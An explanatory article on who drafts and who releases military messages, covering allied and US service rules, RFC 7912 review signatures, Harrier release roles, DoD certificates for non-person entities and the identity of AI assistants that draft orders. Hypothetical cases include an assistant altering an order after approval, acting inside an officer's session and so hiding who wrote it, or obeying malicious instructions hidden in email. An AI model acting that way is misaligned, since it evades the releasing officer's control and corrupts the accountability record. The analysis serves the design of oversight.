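# Message release authority and AI assistants: who drafts a military message and who authorises it

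## Originator, drafter and releasing officer

Armed forces conduct much of their official business through formal messages, which pass from one organisation to another and carry the authority of a command regardless of who typed them. In allied practice, a drafter writes the text and a releasing officer authorises its transmission. The same person may do both, but they remain separate acts, and only releasing the message commits the command.

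Staffs can now use AI assistants for part of this work. An AI assistant is software built on a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text), and it helps a staff by reading, writing or acting through other software. An agent is an AI assistant that can also take actions, such as sending an email.

Suppose a battalion's operations section asks an AI assistant for a fragmentary order, a short order that changes or adds to an operation order already in force. Under the new order, fuel trucks will meet a company at a different crossroads, two hours earlier than planned. The assistant writes the text, fills in the addressees and marks the message for urgent handling. An officer looks at the screen and presses "send". Who released the message, and what did that person vouch for?

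The officer released it. What the officer vouched for takes longer to answer, because release carries duties that the button does not show.

### The three roles

The standard definitions come from the Combined Communications-Electronics Board's *Communication Instructions General* (ACP 121, 2004), a manual that Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States maintain together. Paragraph 302 defines the originator as the command, formation, unit or headquarters on whose authority the message goes out. The drafter is the person who "actually composes the message". The releasing officer is the person who authorises transmission "for, and in the name of, the originator".

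The originator is responsible for both drafting and release, so a badly drafted or carelessly released message is still the command's message, and addressees will act on it as such. The form gives the command's designation in the "From" block and the names of the drafter and releaser at the foot.

In the fuel case, the battalion is the originator and the officer at the screen is the releasing officer. The assistant did the drafter's work, although the definition describes the drafter as a "person". One could argue that the drafter was whoever asked for the text and accepted it.

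These definitions come from edition G. EverySpec's *ACP 121 (G), Communications Instructions, General*, an entry in an online library of military standards, lists two later editions, H from 2007 and I from October 2010. The forewords to editions G and I name the same five nations, and their only substantive difference is that amendments now follow a separate publication, ACP 198. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Organizational Messaging Service* (2025), the current instruction for the network that carries formal messages for the US Department of Defense, is stronger evidence that the principle has lasted. It still requires the originating organisation to approve every message for release before it is sent.

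### The releasing officer's eight duties

In paragraph 304 the Combined Communications-Electronics Board gives the releasing officer eight duties. In ordinary words they are:

1. Decide whether the message is necessary. If a letter or some other means will do, the officer should not send a message.
2. Check the type of message and its addressees. A message can go to one addressee, to several who all see each other's names, to several who do not (a "book" message), or to a wide standing distribution. Each addressee is there either to act or for information, and the originator should leave out anyone who needs neither.
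3. Make sure the drafter has used the prescribed form. Every item then sits where the communications staff expect it, whatever language the drafter writes in.
4. Make sure the text follows the drafting rules. Many of these exist to prevent misreading. A reader could take FIVE FORTY SIX for 5406, for instance, so drafters spell out each digit. They describe a night by both its dates, and they normally open an exercise message with the word EXERCISE so that nobody outside the exercise takes alarm.
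5. Determine the security classification, which controls who may handle the message and how.
6. Determine the precedence, meaning the urgency that sets the order of handling. Action addressees and information addressees can have different ones.
7. Sign or authorise the message. This is the release itself.
8. Forward the message to whoever will transmit it.

The officer performs duties 7 and 8 together by pressing "send". The other six are judgements the officer should already have made, and the click does not show whether those judgements were made.

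The releasing officer should authorise a message as unclassified only if sure that no aspect of it has security implications. But the higher markings lose their meaning when officers use them too freely.

Precedence has four levels:

| Precedence | Time objective, from acceptance to delivery |
|---|---|
| Flash | As fast as humanly possible, under 10 minutes |
| Immediate | Between half an hour and an hour |
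| Priority | Between one hour and six |
| Routine | Between three hours and the opening of the next working day |

The officer must weigh how urgent the matter is for the addressee, since an important message is not always urgent. The officer must also consider time zones, because a communications centre delivers everything above Routine on arrival, even at night. If every office marks its traffic as urgent, the system can no longer put the urgent messages first. In the fuel case, the assistant chose the precedence, but the officer adopted that choice by pressing "send" and is now responsible for it.

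None of the eight duties requires the officer to confirm that the facts in the message are right or that the plan is sound. Duty 4 comes closest, since the drafting rules require a message to state exactly what its author means, but a brief, unambiguous order that sends the trucks to the wrong crossroads would satisfy it. ACP 121 is a communications manual, so its list covers faults in the message itself rather than in the facts or plan it conveys. Whoever has the power to speak in the command's name is responsible for the substance, and national rules cover that responsibility in more detail.

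### How the US Navy and Army divide the work

Under NTP 3, the US Navy's manual for users of naval telecommunications, the releaser's signature validates the contents of the message, affirms that the drafter has complied with the drafting instructions, and authorises transmission. By that standard, the officer in the fuel case vouched for the message's contents, including the crossroads.

The Navy drafter is responsible for clear and concise text, correct addresses, format, classification, precedence and any declassification instructions. The drafter also coordinates the staffing, which means clearing the draft with others in the headquarters who have a stake in it. A Navy checklist from the days of typed forms gives drafters 24 things to verify before the releaser sees the message. They include page numbers, a limit of 69 characters to a line, the difference between a zero and a letter O,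 and the proper use of correction tape, but none concerns whether the message is right. Software can do most of these checks more reliably than a tired officer.

Navy releasers also have managerial duties. They set up staffing procedures that keep messages from piling up, decide whether a message merits electrical transmission, and make sure their people understand MINIMIZE, the procedure for cutting message and telephone traffic in an emergency.

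The Department of the Army's older *Army Regulation 25-11* (1990) divides the work slightly differently. Army drafters obtained the staff coordination and carried messages of Priority and above through the review by hand. The releasing officer then gave "final administrative review and approval", checking that the message matched the commander's policies and that the staff had seen it. The regulation also forbade the releasing officer to hold a message back for minor improvements such as punctuation, grammar or a preferred word. The releasing officer's job was to decide whether the command should send the message, not to polish its wording.

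The rules differ on who sets a message's precedence and classification. The Combined Communications-Electronics Board has the releasing officer determine both, whereas the Navy and the Army had the drafter choose them and the releaser check them. The services' version probably describes office practice better, since a form normally reaches the releaser already filled in. It also makes the check weaker, because approving a precedence that somebody has already entered takes less thought than choosing one. An officer reviewing an AI assistant's finished draft is in the same position.

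Neither the allied definitions nor Navy practice requires the drafter and the releaser to be different people. A commanding officer who writes a message is both, and the Navy presumes the commanding officer to be the originator as well. Communications officers occasionally draft and release the same message, and a chief petty officer in charge of a detachment may have to do both. The convention does require someone with authority to release the message as a separate act. The usual arrangement also provides a second reader, which a command loses when one person fills both roles. If the officer in the fuel case also wrote the request to the assistant, only one human looked at the order.

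### Who may release what

Release authority belongs to the commander, who can delegate it. *Originator, Drafter, Releasing Officer*, a passage from a US Navy training manual, describes the usual arrangement on a ship or station, in which the communications officer or a department head drafts the message and the commanding officer releases it unless he or she has delegated that authority.

The Department of the Army gave much more detailed instructions on delegation. It told commanders to limit release authority to "the minimum required for mission accomplishment" and to assign it by rank and position, according to the message's precedence.

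| Precedence | Army headquarters | Commands in the continental United States |
|---|---|---|
| Flash | Directorate level or above | Commanders, deputy commanders and chiefs of staff of major commands and their major subordinate commands; others only with written authority |
| Immediate | Directorate level or above | Commanders, deputy commanders and chiefs of staff of major commands; commanders of major subordinate commands and separate organisations; a minimum of other positions, in writing |
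| Priority | Division level (an office, not a combat division) or above | The leaders of these organisations, the chiefs and deputies of their staff elements, and the heads of the first divisions within those elements; other positions in writing |
| Routine | Lower levels, for specific subjects and under instructions | As for Priority; lower levels in writing, with limits on subject |

The higher a message's precedence, the fewer people could release it. Flash was for messages such as reports of first contact with the enemy, or orders recalling aircraft about to bomb a target that friendly troops had unexpectedly occupied. A false Flash message could do its damage within minutes. Only the national command authority and certain designated commanders could use the emergency command precedence, which ranked above Flash and interrupted other traffic already in the system. At the bottom of the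 scale, the Army let more people release messages but limited the subjects they could write about, and it had commanders review Routine messages after transmission.

Some permissions cannot be given for a whole class of messages. The Combined Communications-Electronics Board allows a classified message below Top Secret to be sent in plain language during tactical operations when there is no time to encrypt it and the enemy could not act on the information soon enough to matter. The commanding officer or an authorised representative must approve each of these messages separately.

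Current American policy lets each organisation choose who releases its messages. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require the originating organisation to approve a message but do not limit how a local system handles it before it enters the network. The network's audit records provide non-repudiation of the sending organisation, meaning that the organisation cannot later deny having sent the message. To find out which officer approved it, an investigator would have to look at the organisation's own records.

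### Other meanings of "release"

Military documents use the same word for two other decisions, and it is easy to confuse them with message release.

Public release means that anyone may read a document. The 2025 instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff carries a notice approving it for public release with unlimited distribution. This notice applies to the publication of the instruction and does not authorise anyone to send a message.

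Foreign disclosure is the decision to let another government see classified military information. In the United States, a separate policy governs it, National Disclosure Policy-1, which the National Security Council established with the President's approval. ACP 121 also uses "releasable" in this sense, in the same chapter that sets out the duties of the releasing officer. The marking EYES ONLY, preceded by the names of one or more nations, means that the information is not "releasable" outside those nations.

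An officer can therefore have full authority to release a message but no authority to disclose its contents to an ally on the address list. The officer should notice this conflict when checking the addressees, the second of the eight duties. From here on, "release" means message release only.

### The paper form and the communications centre

Paper message forms showed the division of labour on a single sheet. The Combined Communications-Electronics Board's specimen form, based on the British one, has blocks for precedence, originator, addressees, classification and text. The drafter enters a rank, name, branch and telephone number at the foot. The releasing officer adds the same particulars in a separate box and signs by hand. Another part of the form is for the communications centre, and neither the drafter nor the releasing officer may write in it. The American equivalent was DD Form 173.

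Once the releasing officer had signed, the form was supposed to go to the centre without delay, because a stack of messages arriving at the end of the working day would have defeated the precedence system. An operator there worked out the routing, chose a channel, transmitted the message and recorded the times. The form also has an operator's box for a "Final Check".

So three people might handle the sheet. The drafter was responsible for getting the text right, and the releasing officer for deciding whether the command should say it. Judging from the boxes they filled in, operators kept track of where the message had to go, by what route, and whether it had gone.

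No general rule required the operator to check the signature against a list and reject a form that lacked a proper one. The Department of the Army stated that its telecommunications centres would not validate or authenticate signatures, and it made commanders responsible for controlling releasers. Army centres did use signature cards, but for customers who came to collect traffic. An Army centre could presumably have accepted a convincing forgery, although the regulation forbade soldiers and employees to send one knowingly. Orders have separate signature rules.

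The centre gave some protection even where nobody checked the signature. Someone other than the releaser had to process the form, and the delay between signing and sending left time to withdraw the message. The Combined Communications-Electronics Board also wants supervisors to examine transmitted messages regularly, perhaps daily or weekly, to see whether releasing officers and communications staff are following procedure.

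By 2004 the Board expected a growing number of releasing officers to have direct access to message systems from terminals on their desks. Its stated concern was that these officers would need briefing on MINIMIZE and close contact with the communications staff. But an officer at such a terminal can sign and forward a message in one step, without handing a paper copy to an operator. Any check before transmission then depends on the officer's own care or on the software.

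## How messaging software enforces release

Messaging software can make release a condition of sending. A mail server can hold back every message that lacks a valid approval from someone on its list of releasers, whereas the US Army's paper communications centres transmitted messages without validating the signatures on the forms. But the server checks accounts and cryptographic keys, and cannot verify who or what is using them.

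*Message Authorizing Email Header Field* (Melnikov, 2016) sets out such a procedure for email. It is better known as RFC 7912, its number in the Requests for Comments series, which carries the internet's technical specifications. The document is informational, neither an internet standard nor a candidate to become one, and the series editor makes no statement about its value for implementation. Melnikov wrote it at Isode, a British company that sells military messaging software.

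The main standards for formal messaging are ACP 123, from the same five-nation board as ACP 121, and NATO's STANAG 4406. Both use special heading extensions to identify military messages in X.400, a family of messaging standards separate from internet email. Melnikov maps fields between X.400 and email. The list of authorising users becomes a line in the email, and the "originator" field becomes the "From" line, so "originator" in these systems can mean one person's mailbox instead of a command.

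### From draft to border server

Suppose that a sergeant drafts the fuel order and a captain must release it. Under RFC 7912 the order goes through these steps:

1. The sergeant presses "send". The draft may carry the sergeant's digital signature, but it has no authorising header. (A header is a labelled line above the text of an email, such as "To" or "Subject".)
2. The submission server, which accepts outgoing mail, diverts the draft to a mailbox that the captain can open. Melnikov leaves the mechanism to the organisation. The server might divert all mail that releasers did not submit themselves, or all mail that lacks the authorising header or a valid review signature.
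3. The captain's mail program verifies that the draft came from the sergeant, for example by checking the sergeant's signature.
4. The program looks for an existing approval in the captain's name. A badly configured mail system can send the same message round in a loop, and an attacker can insert a false approval. If the approval is genuine, the program goes straight to step 7. If not, it returns the message to the sender or sends it to a mailbox for suspected abuse.
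5. The program shows the captain the content. The captain can approve the order, return it with an explanation, discard it, forward it to another releaser or take over as its drafter.
6. On approval, the program adds the captain's address to the authorising header, whose full name is MMHS-Authorizing-Users, and should let the captain protect that entry with a review signature.
7. The program releases the order to the mail system, or passes it to the next releaser if the organisation requires more than one.
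8. A border server, at the edge of the organisation's network, checks that the header is present and valid and that the signatures are valid too. Servers that deliver mail inside the organisation make the same check, except on mail for the releasers themselves, since drafts could not otherwise reach them.

The header names whoever approved the message, but anyone able to edit an email can write one. The review signature is a digital signature, which is much harder to fake. The captain's program computes it from the exact text and a private key that only the captain should hold. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that this private key made the signature and that the text has not changed since. Melnikov therefore wants software to verify the signature, or a similar protection, whenever it relies on the header. An organisation can run the procedure without review signatures,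 but a forged approval is then more likely to get through.

Encryption could also prevent review, because a releaser cannot inspect a message that only the addressee can read. Senders must therefore encrypt each message for every releaser as well as the addressee. If a releaser's program cannot decrypt a draft, it should normally notify the sender.

The border check verifies that a listed releaser's account approved the exact text of a message, but not that the officer performed the six duties that require judgement.

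### When the text changes after approval

A signature covers the exact text, so correcting one comma invalidates it. Under Melnikov's rule, a releaser whose changes invalidate the existing signatures becomes the drafter and must apply any protections again. If a captain edits an order that a sergeant has signed, the captain becomes responsible for the new wording. A releaser who chooses to take over as drafter must also get any approvals again, including one a major has already given, because the mail program must remove every existing address from the authorising header.

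The rule does not require a second person to look at the new version. The captain can both draft and release it, as the convention allows on paper. The rule also applies only when a change breaks a signature. Drafters do not have to sign, so an unsigned draft can be changed without triggering the rule.

Suppose an AI assistant changes the order after the captain has approved it. The assistant has read a new report on the state of the road and moves the meeting back by half an hour. The result depends on where it makes the change.

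Review signatures are most useful when the assistant alters an order that the captain has already signed and that is waiting on a server. The signature no longer matches the text, so the border server should stop the message. The assistant cannot produce a valid signature without the captain's key. It can only submit the altered text as a new draft, which the captain would have to release.

These safeguards do not help if the assistant works inside the captain's mail program and changes the text between the captain's last look and signing, as a writing aid that corrects grammar on sending would. The program signs the altered order, the signature is valid, and the border server lets it through. If the sergeant had signed the draft, the alteration would also make the captain the drafter of words the captain never saw. Melnikov's rule covers changes the releaser makes, and the software cannot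 distinguish those from changes a tool makes in the releaser's name. A mail program could prevent this by locking the text at approval and signing exactly what the officer had on the screen.

### When software does the checking

Melnikov also allows software to make some of the releaser's checks, and gives a keyword search as the example. In a military office, such a search might catch a code name that does not belong in an unclassified message, or an exercise message that does not begin with the word EXERCISE. A language model could also compare the crossroads in the fuel order with the one in the operation order, or point out that an addressee has no part in the move, and Melnikov's wording does not rule this out.

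The wording allows only "some" of the checks to be automatic, however, and Melnikov's definition requires the releaser to "inspect and authorize" each draft. An AI checker fits that definition if it flags problems and leaves the decision to the captain, but not if it clears messages and has the captain's program sign them unopened.

Melnikov defines the releaser as a mailbox belonging to a user or a group of users, and a server can test only whether the right key signed for that mailbox. The servers would accept the message whether an officer read the order closely, an officer clicked because the checker had found nothing wrong, or a program signed by itself, since all three would produce the same header and an equally valid signature.

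The risk is smaller if the checker can only reject messages. It might delay an urgent order by mistake, but it could not commit the command to anything.

### The rights in a working product

Isode's *Draft, Review and Release* describes how Harrier, the company's web-based program, handles the same process. Melnikov wrote RFC 7912 while at Isode. As a vendor's account of its own product, the paper is good evidence of what settings Harrier offers but weak evidence of how well they work in a busy headquarters.

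Administrators first set up the roles in an organisation, such as "CHIEF ENGINEER" or "FIRE OFFICER", and give each role a mailbox. One person can hold several roles, and several people can share one, for example to cover shifts. Every role can review messages. Its other rights depend on the setting:

| Type of role | Setting | What the role can do |
|---|---|---|
| Releaser | Can Draft | Release messages, and also draft them |
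| Releaser | Always Send Directly | Release messages, but not act as a drafter |
| Not a releaser | Can Draft | Draft only |
| Not a releaser | Always Send Directly | Send any message without a releaser; never drafts |
| Not a releaser | Draft or Send Direct | Draft any message, and send some without a releaser |

A direct-send right lets a role that is not a releaser send some or all of its messages. Isode justifies sending without a workflow by arguing that senior officers do not need one for straightforward messages and that some routine messages do not require a senior officer's involvement.

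Administrators can limit the "Draft or Send Direct" setting in three ways. They can cap the priority of the messages a role sends by itself. They can list the subjects on which the role may send, using Subject Indicator Codes, which receiving organisations use to route a message to the right desk. Or they can let the role send on any subject except those with certain codes, such as sensitive subjects. The US Army's old regulation similarly let lower levels release Routine messages on specific subjects.

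These limits apply to a message's labels, which the sender chooses. Isode describes no check that the priority or code suits the text. A clerk who marks an urgent matter as Routine, or picks the wrong code, can therefore send a message that should have gone to a releaser. Training and fear of a reprimand help keep a human clerk's labels accurate, but a command that uses an AI assistant depends on the assistant to label each message correctly.

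For everything else, the drafter picks a releaser from a list and can add approvers, who see the message first. Each approver can pass it on or reject it with comments, and people in the workflow can also change the route. The releaser gets the same view with a "Release" button. Harrier encloses the draft, exactly as it is meant to go out, inside another message and keeps the comments outside the draft. The format also has a separate reply for recipients who have not reviewed the draft, which Isode treats as "no objection" rather than formal approval.

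### Three ways to connect an AI assistant

Neither Melnikov nor Isode discusses AI assistants. But an assistant needs an account to use the mail system, and which account it uses determines how much the software can enforce.

The battalion could give the assistant its own account, with permission only to draft. In Harrier this would be a role, say OPS ASSISTANT, with the "Can Draft" setting. The assistant writes the fuel order, the system sends it to the captain as a draft from OPS ASSISTANT, and the captain reads it and presses "Release". Melnikov defines a drafter as "any email user" who composes a message that needs authorisation, which fits software better than the allied manual's "person". The server enforces the restriction, so it holds even if the assistant misreads its instructions or follows malicious instructions hidden in an incoming email.

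This arrangement has two weak points. The record names the assistant and the captain but not the person who asked for the order. Also, a Harrier drafter picks the releaser, so the assistant would choose who checks its work unless the administrators offer it only one name.

Alternatively, the battalion could let the assistant's account send certain messages directly, such as Routine messages with a supply code. The fuel order would still go to the captain because the assistant marked it for urgent handling, but the same order marked Routine would go straight to the trucks. Under RFC 7912 the border server would still check for an authorising header, so the administrators would have to list the assistant among the releasers or exempt its messages from the check. The record would accurately show that the assistant sent the order and that no officer approved it. An investigator would start with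 the earlier human decision to give the assistant the right to send such messages.

The easiest setup is to let the assistant work in the captain's own session. The captain logs in with a smart card, and the assistant types and clicks in the mail program as the captain would. Because the message comes from the captain's account, a server that diverts only mail not submitted by a releaser does not hold it. The captain's key signs the message, the header names the captain, and the border check succeeds.

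Every part of the system is working, but the drafter and releaser are now the same account. The captain may have written the message, read the assistant's draft before sending it, or been away when the assistant sent it. The mail system receives the same data in all three cases, so no check on the message can tell them apart. Asking for the card's PIN at every signature would require the captain to be present briefly, but it would not show who wrote the text.

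For an order written at 14:02, the message log might look like this afterwards:

| Arrangement | Drafted by | Released by |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's own account, draft only | OPS ASSISTANT, 14:02 | Captain, 14:05 |
| Assistant's own account, direct send | OPS ASSISTANT, 14:02 | No releaser |
| Captain's session | Captain, 14:02 | Captain, 14:02 |

If the assistant used the captain's session, the log would not show whether the captain had read the order or whether the assistant had written it. An officer who wrote a bad order could blame the assistant, and nobody could use the log to disprove the claim. The assistant's own history might show what happened, if somebody had kept it and could match it to the message.

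Shared accounts make the record of who did what less clear, even without AI. Several people can occupy one Harrier role. Melnikov also lets an organisation hide its releasers behind a group address, so recipients learn only that somebody in the group approved the message. In both cases the command needs its own log of which person or program was using the account at the time.

### Certificates for non-person entities

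An assistant with its own account needs a way to prove its identity to the server, and American defence rules already provide one. *Public Key Infrastructure and Public Key Enabling* (2023) contains the rules for certificates, the electronic documents that tie a public key to a name, across the US Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War. It distinguishes people from "non-person entities", such as devices, services, software processes and AI bots. Defence organisations may issue certificates to AI that acts on behalf of individuals or organisations.

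A non-person entity may work for somebody, but it "must be independently authorized" to perform any action. An assistant therefore does not get the captain's right to release messages by working for the captain. On unclassified networks, certificates from the department's portal for non-person entities may not be used as user certificates.

The instruction leaves some doubt about whether an assistant could sign a draft. It permits medium-assurance software certificates for encrypting email but not for signing it, and non-person entities usually have software certificates. An assistant might therefore be able to log in but lack a certificate for signing. Under RFC 7912, the submission server can work around this by adding its own signature to confirm where the draft came from.

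The instruction has no rules specifically for an AI assistant in an officer's session, but its rules for the staffs of generals, admirals and senior civilian executives come close. These staff members can have their own credentials and may use them to sign an email on behalf of the general, but never as the general. The DoD also forbids its organisations to issue staff a credential that asserts the general's identity, calling this a violation of "a fundamental principle of identity assurance". Generals must keep control of their own cards and may not share a card or PIN, even with their staff. When watch officers take turns at the same post, only one may hold the post's credential at a time, and the organisation must have them sign in and out.

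An assistant in the captain's session signs as the officer, which the DoD forbids a general's aide to do. The DoD's rules could be read to cover only senior leaders and the people around them, not a captain's software. But the reason for the rules applies equally to a captain, because a signature proves little if someone or something other than its owner can make it.

The DoD's *Identity Authentication for Information Systems* (2023) requires software that acts as an authorised user, such as an unattended bot, to log in under the same rules as a person seeking the same information. For the most sensitive resources, this normally means using a certificate held in hardware. A sponsor generally vouches for the software's identity at the start. The instruction also classes anyone with approval authority in a workflow as a "functional privileged user", which fits a releaser well. On that reading,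 an assistant that can only draft is a general user and would become a privileged one if it were given the power to release.

The DoD requires general-purpose user authentication services to log every request. A command also needs the message log, because the authentication log could show that the captain's card opened a session at 08:00 but not who or what wrote the fuel order at 14:02.

These rules are current. The Department of War's official list, *DoW Instructions*, includes changes dated as late as September 2026 and shows no amendment to either instruction. It also lists a companion instruction, DoD (2024), on managing access to information systems for both people and non-person entities.

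The system for issuing certificates appears to work. *Public Key Infrastructure (PKI) Increment 2*, an assessment by the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) covering fiscal year 2024, found it "operationally effective", including the part for non-person entities. But the finding concerned secure exchanges between users and network devices, which is simpler than recording what an AI assistant did and for whom.

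A certificate may also be less useful outside the department. In August 2026 an official told Breaking Defense (2026) that the US government had no unified system across agencies for identifying non-human users. The official described the emerging requirement as a kind of digital birth certificate for AI agents, which would be the basis for deciding what each agent may do.

### NIST's work on agent identity

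The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has begun work on how to connect an AI agent's actions to the person behind them. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlines a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to AI agents. The paper is a February 2026 draft for comment and sets no rules. Galluzzo (2026) puts the number of formal responses at over 600 in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the programme entry for a conference session scheduled for November 2026.

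Booth and colleagues list office work, computer security and software development as possible uses, but not military messaging. Several of their aims would still fill gaps in the arrangements above. They want access systems to tell agents from humans, which is impossible while an assistant uses the captain's session. They also want to link each agent to specific users, which would supply the missing name of the person who asked for the order. Tracking the prompts and data that an agent received, another of their aims, would let an investigator find the road report that led the assistant to change the time.

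Many questions remain open. Booth and colleagues ask how to handle an agent that acts "on behalf of" someone, and how to tie its identity to a human's when a human must approve its actions. They ask how agents can keep a tamper-proof log of their actions and intent, and how to trace an action back to a human authorisation that the person cannot later deny. They also ask how to give an agent only the permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do. A draft-only account partly answers this last question for messages, since the command doesn't need to predict what the assistant will write as long as the assistant cannot send it.

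OAuth, one of the standards under consideration, lets a service give software a limited token so that the user does not have to hand over a password. With this token, the captain could let the assistant prepare drafts under its own identity instead of through the captain's session. The log could then show "OPS ASSISTANT, for the captain", much as an aide signs on behalf of a general. The captain would still have to release the order with a credential that the assistant cannot use.

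## Release of fragmentary orders and chat messages

The battalion could issue the fuel order as a formal message, a signed document, a radio call or a chat message. Different rules, or only habits, govern who may issue it in each case.

*FM 101-5, Staff Officers Field Manual* (1940), a US Army handbook for headquarters staffs, made the commander alone answerable to the next superior for everything the unit did or failed to do. The commander could not shift that responsibility to the staff. Orders passed from the commander of the higher unit to the commander of the lower one, regardless of who had written them.

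### Signing a written order

A US Army operation order has five paragraphs: situation, mission, execution, supply and support, and command and communications. *Annexes To Operation Orders*, a training text from the 1990s, lists the parts that come after these and make the order official as the signature, annexes, distribution, authentication and classification.

The commander or an authorised representative signs the original copy of the order, and a representative adds the words "For the Commander". The headquarters keeps the signed original in its files. The U.S. Army's *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (FM 6-0, 2014) included this rule in its order format. In 2022 the Army replaced that manual's appendices on orders with a new edition of FM 5-0, *Planning and Orders Production*.

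"For the Commander" works much like a releasing officer's signature on a formal message. The format does not specify who the commander's representative is. In a battalion, it is usually the executive officer, who is second in command, or the operations officer, but this is custom and depends on what the commander has delegated.

The authentication block begins with the word "OFFICIAL" and gives the name and position of a staff officer, normally the operations officer. It dates from a time when subordinate units received copies with the commander's name typed at the bottom. Because anyone could type a name, a staff officer signed to vouch that the copy was genuine. The training text therefore leaves authentication off the original. By 2014 the Army required it only when the commander had not signed the original.

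An order also carries the date and time it was signed, and it takes effect then unless its instructions give another time. If an AI assistant filled in the time it wrote the draft instead, the order would take effect before anyone had approved it.

In *7-41 Signature*, part of a Marine Corps University online planning course, the commander reviews and signs the basic order but not necessarily each annex or appendix. A common mistake, according to the course, is to sign before the staff has found and corrected the gaps and contradictions. The staff is supposed to compare the parts of the order with each other, and then with the orders of other headquarters, before it asks for a signature. An AI assistant could help with both comparisons, but it could also make the mistake more common, because a commander is more likely to sign a draft that looks finished.

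The Marine Corps requires stricter paperwork for delegated signatures on ordinary correspondence than the Army's order format requires for orders. According to Semper Admin Portal's *Naval Correspondence Messages*, a guide for administrative staff, a commander delegates "by direction" authority on DD Form 577. The administrative chief keeps the forms on file and checks the scope of the delegation each time a letter goes to a delegated signer. The office renews the delegations each year, or when the commander changes, and keeps the file for ten years. A battalion could keep a similar list of who may sign which fragmentary orders, and a mail server could then enforce it.

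The last step is the recipient's acknowledgement. An order normally ends with the instruction "Acknowledge", and a unit that does so confirms that it has received and understood the order. In radio procedure, "Roger" means only that the operator received the transmission, whereas "Wilco" means that the addressee understands it and will comply. An email read receipt is a weaker confirmation than either. If the fuel company had an assistant that acknowledged incoming orders automatically, the battalion would believe that somebody there had understood an order even if nobody had opened it.

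### What changes in a fragmentary order

A fragmentary order follows the same sequence as the full order, and it can be written or spoken. It instructs the subordinate and supporting commanders and informs higher and neighbouring headquarters. In the fuel case, most paragraphs would read "No change", and the new crossroads and time would take two lines.

"No change" is easy to overlook in review, but it is an instruction to carry on as before, and it can be wrong. Suppose the original order had military police controlling traffic at the old crossroads. If the assistant moves the trucks but writes "No change" in the paragraph with the military police's task, both of the new lines are correct but the police are in the wrong place. The captain has to open the original order to catch this, because the fragmentary order does not contain the text that should have changed.

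*Combat Orders*, an appendix to an older manual for battalion task forces, describes warning orders and fragmentary orders as the usual means of communicating in combat. It recommends that commanders give fragmentary orders face to face when possible, and keep them brief if they have to use the radio. A unit's standing procedures can shorten an order further, because the order doesn't need to repeat them.

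Fragmentary orders leave very little time for review. *An Approach to Rapid Company and Platoon Planning in a Time Constrained Environment* (Perez, 2025), written for the Army's lessons-learned centre, describes small units that have one to two hours to plan after a fragmentary order arrives from above. Army courses usually give students four to eight hours. By a common Army rule of thumb, a headquarters uses no more than a third of the available time and leaves the rest to its subordinates. If the trucks must move three hours from now, the battalion has an hour to decide, write, check and issue the order, and waiting twenty minutes for a signature takes up a third of that hour.

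Commanders delegate work on fragmentary orders to their staff. The U.S. Army's *Staff Organization and Operations* (FM 101-5, 1997) made the operations officer responsible for preparing, coordinating, authenticating, publishing and distributing orders, including fragmentary ones. The same officer could therefore oversee the drafting of a fragmentary order and authenticate it. The commander still had to approve the order, but the manual left room for approval in a few words, or in advance through guidance on what the staff could change by itself.

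The watch officer, whom the Army often calls a battle captain, works under the operations officer and runs the operations centre for a shift, often as the most senior person awake there. The watch officer's authority to issue orders comes from the commander's guidance and the unit's standing procedures, and it varies between battalions. One watch officer may be free to move a fuel delivery, while another would have to wake the operations officer first. An AI assistant's training on the Army's general manuals would not cover these local rules, so the battalion would have to supply them.

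### Spoken orders and the written copy

An order does not need a signature to be binding. Under the Manual for Courts-Martial, which contains the rules of American military justice, neither the form of an order nor the means of transmitting it matters as long as the order is understandable. The officer who gives it must have authority to do so, which can come from law, regulation or the custom of the service. The Army's format for written orders calls for a signature, which is good evidence that the commander issued the order, but a soldier cannot refuse a clear spoken order just because nobody has signed it.

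When a commander speaks an order directly to a subordinate, composing and issuing it happen together, with no separate release step. Radio users have other protections. A station can challenge another to authenticate itself by giving the correct reply from a code table that both hold. The sender can also ask the receiver to read the whole transmission back, which catches a wrong grid reference or a misheard time before anyone acts on the order. Neither reading back nor a signature shows whether the order was wise.

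The written version follows the oral order. The 1997 format has a line near the top for changes from oral orders, where the staff enters either "No change from oral orders" or the paragraphs that differ. The commander has, in effect, approved the order twice. The second approval comes after the unit has begun to act, so the written version mainly corrects misunderstandings and gives the next shift something to read.

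An AI assistant could write this second version well from a recording or the watch officer's notes, but it might tidy the commander's words in a way that changes the order. For example, the commander might say "get the fuel up there by four, five at the latest", and the assistant might write "not later than 1600". If the officer then signs under "No change from oral orders", the record is false and the company has lost an hour of leeway. The staff can reduce this risk by keeping the recording or notes with the order.

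### Orders in a chat room

Before chat, command posts relied heavily on people who wrote down what they heard on the radio. *Mission Command* (Bistarkey, 2015), an Army article on the change, opens with a helicopter crew in Iraq who see four insurgents planting a bomb. The crew reports it by radio, soldiers in the command post scramble to transcribe the report, and the staff briefs the brigade commander from the notes. With chat, everyone in the room can read the first report as the sender typed it.

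Forces adopted chat before they had rules for it. In the mid-2000s they used Internet Relay Chat (IRC), an open group-chat system from the 1980s, and commercial services such as Yahoo, MSN and AIM. Many of these programs could not exchange messages with one another. A single IRC server could serve a handful of people or, when linked to others, thousands around the world. In an article on the centre that writes manuals for all the services, Joint Base Langley-Eustis reported that one person called unregulated chat the "wild west", and that it had caused confusion and delays in the field.

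In 2009 the centre issued *Tactical Chat*, a manual of common procedures, and US Central Command made it mandatory throughout its theatre. According to Public Intelligence, a website that collects government documents, the manual gave the services a common language for chat, with conventions for naming and archiving. The services reissued it in 2014 as ATP 6-02.73. Chat remains part of current doctrine. *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Multi-Service Brevity Codes* (2025), published by the same centre under its newer name, ALSSA, adds another chat abbreviation to the services' shared list of short codes.

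An officer's order given in chat is as binding as a spoken one, provided it is understandable and the officer has authority over the recipient. But a charge of wilfully disobeying a superior officer also requires that the recipient knew the order came from one, which is harder to prove in chat. On a basic IRC server, users choose their own nicknames. Military rooms usually name users by unit and position, so readers know what job the writer is doing but not who is at the keyboard after a shift change.

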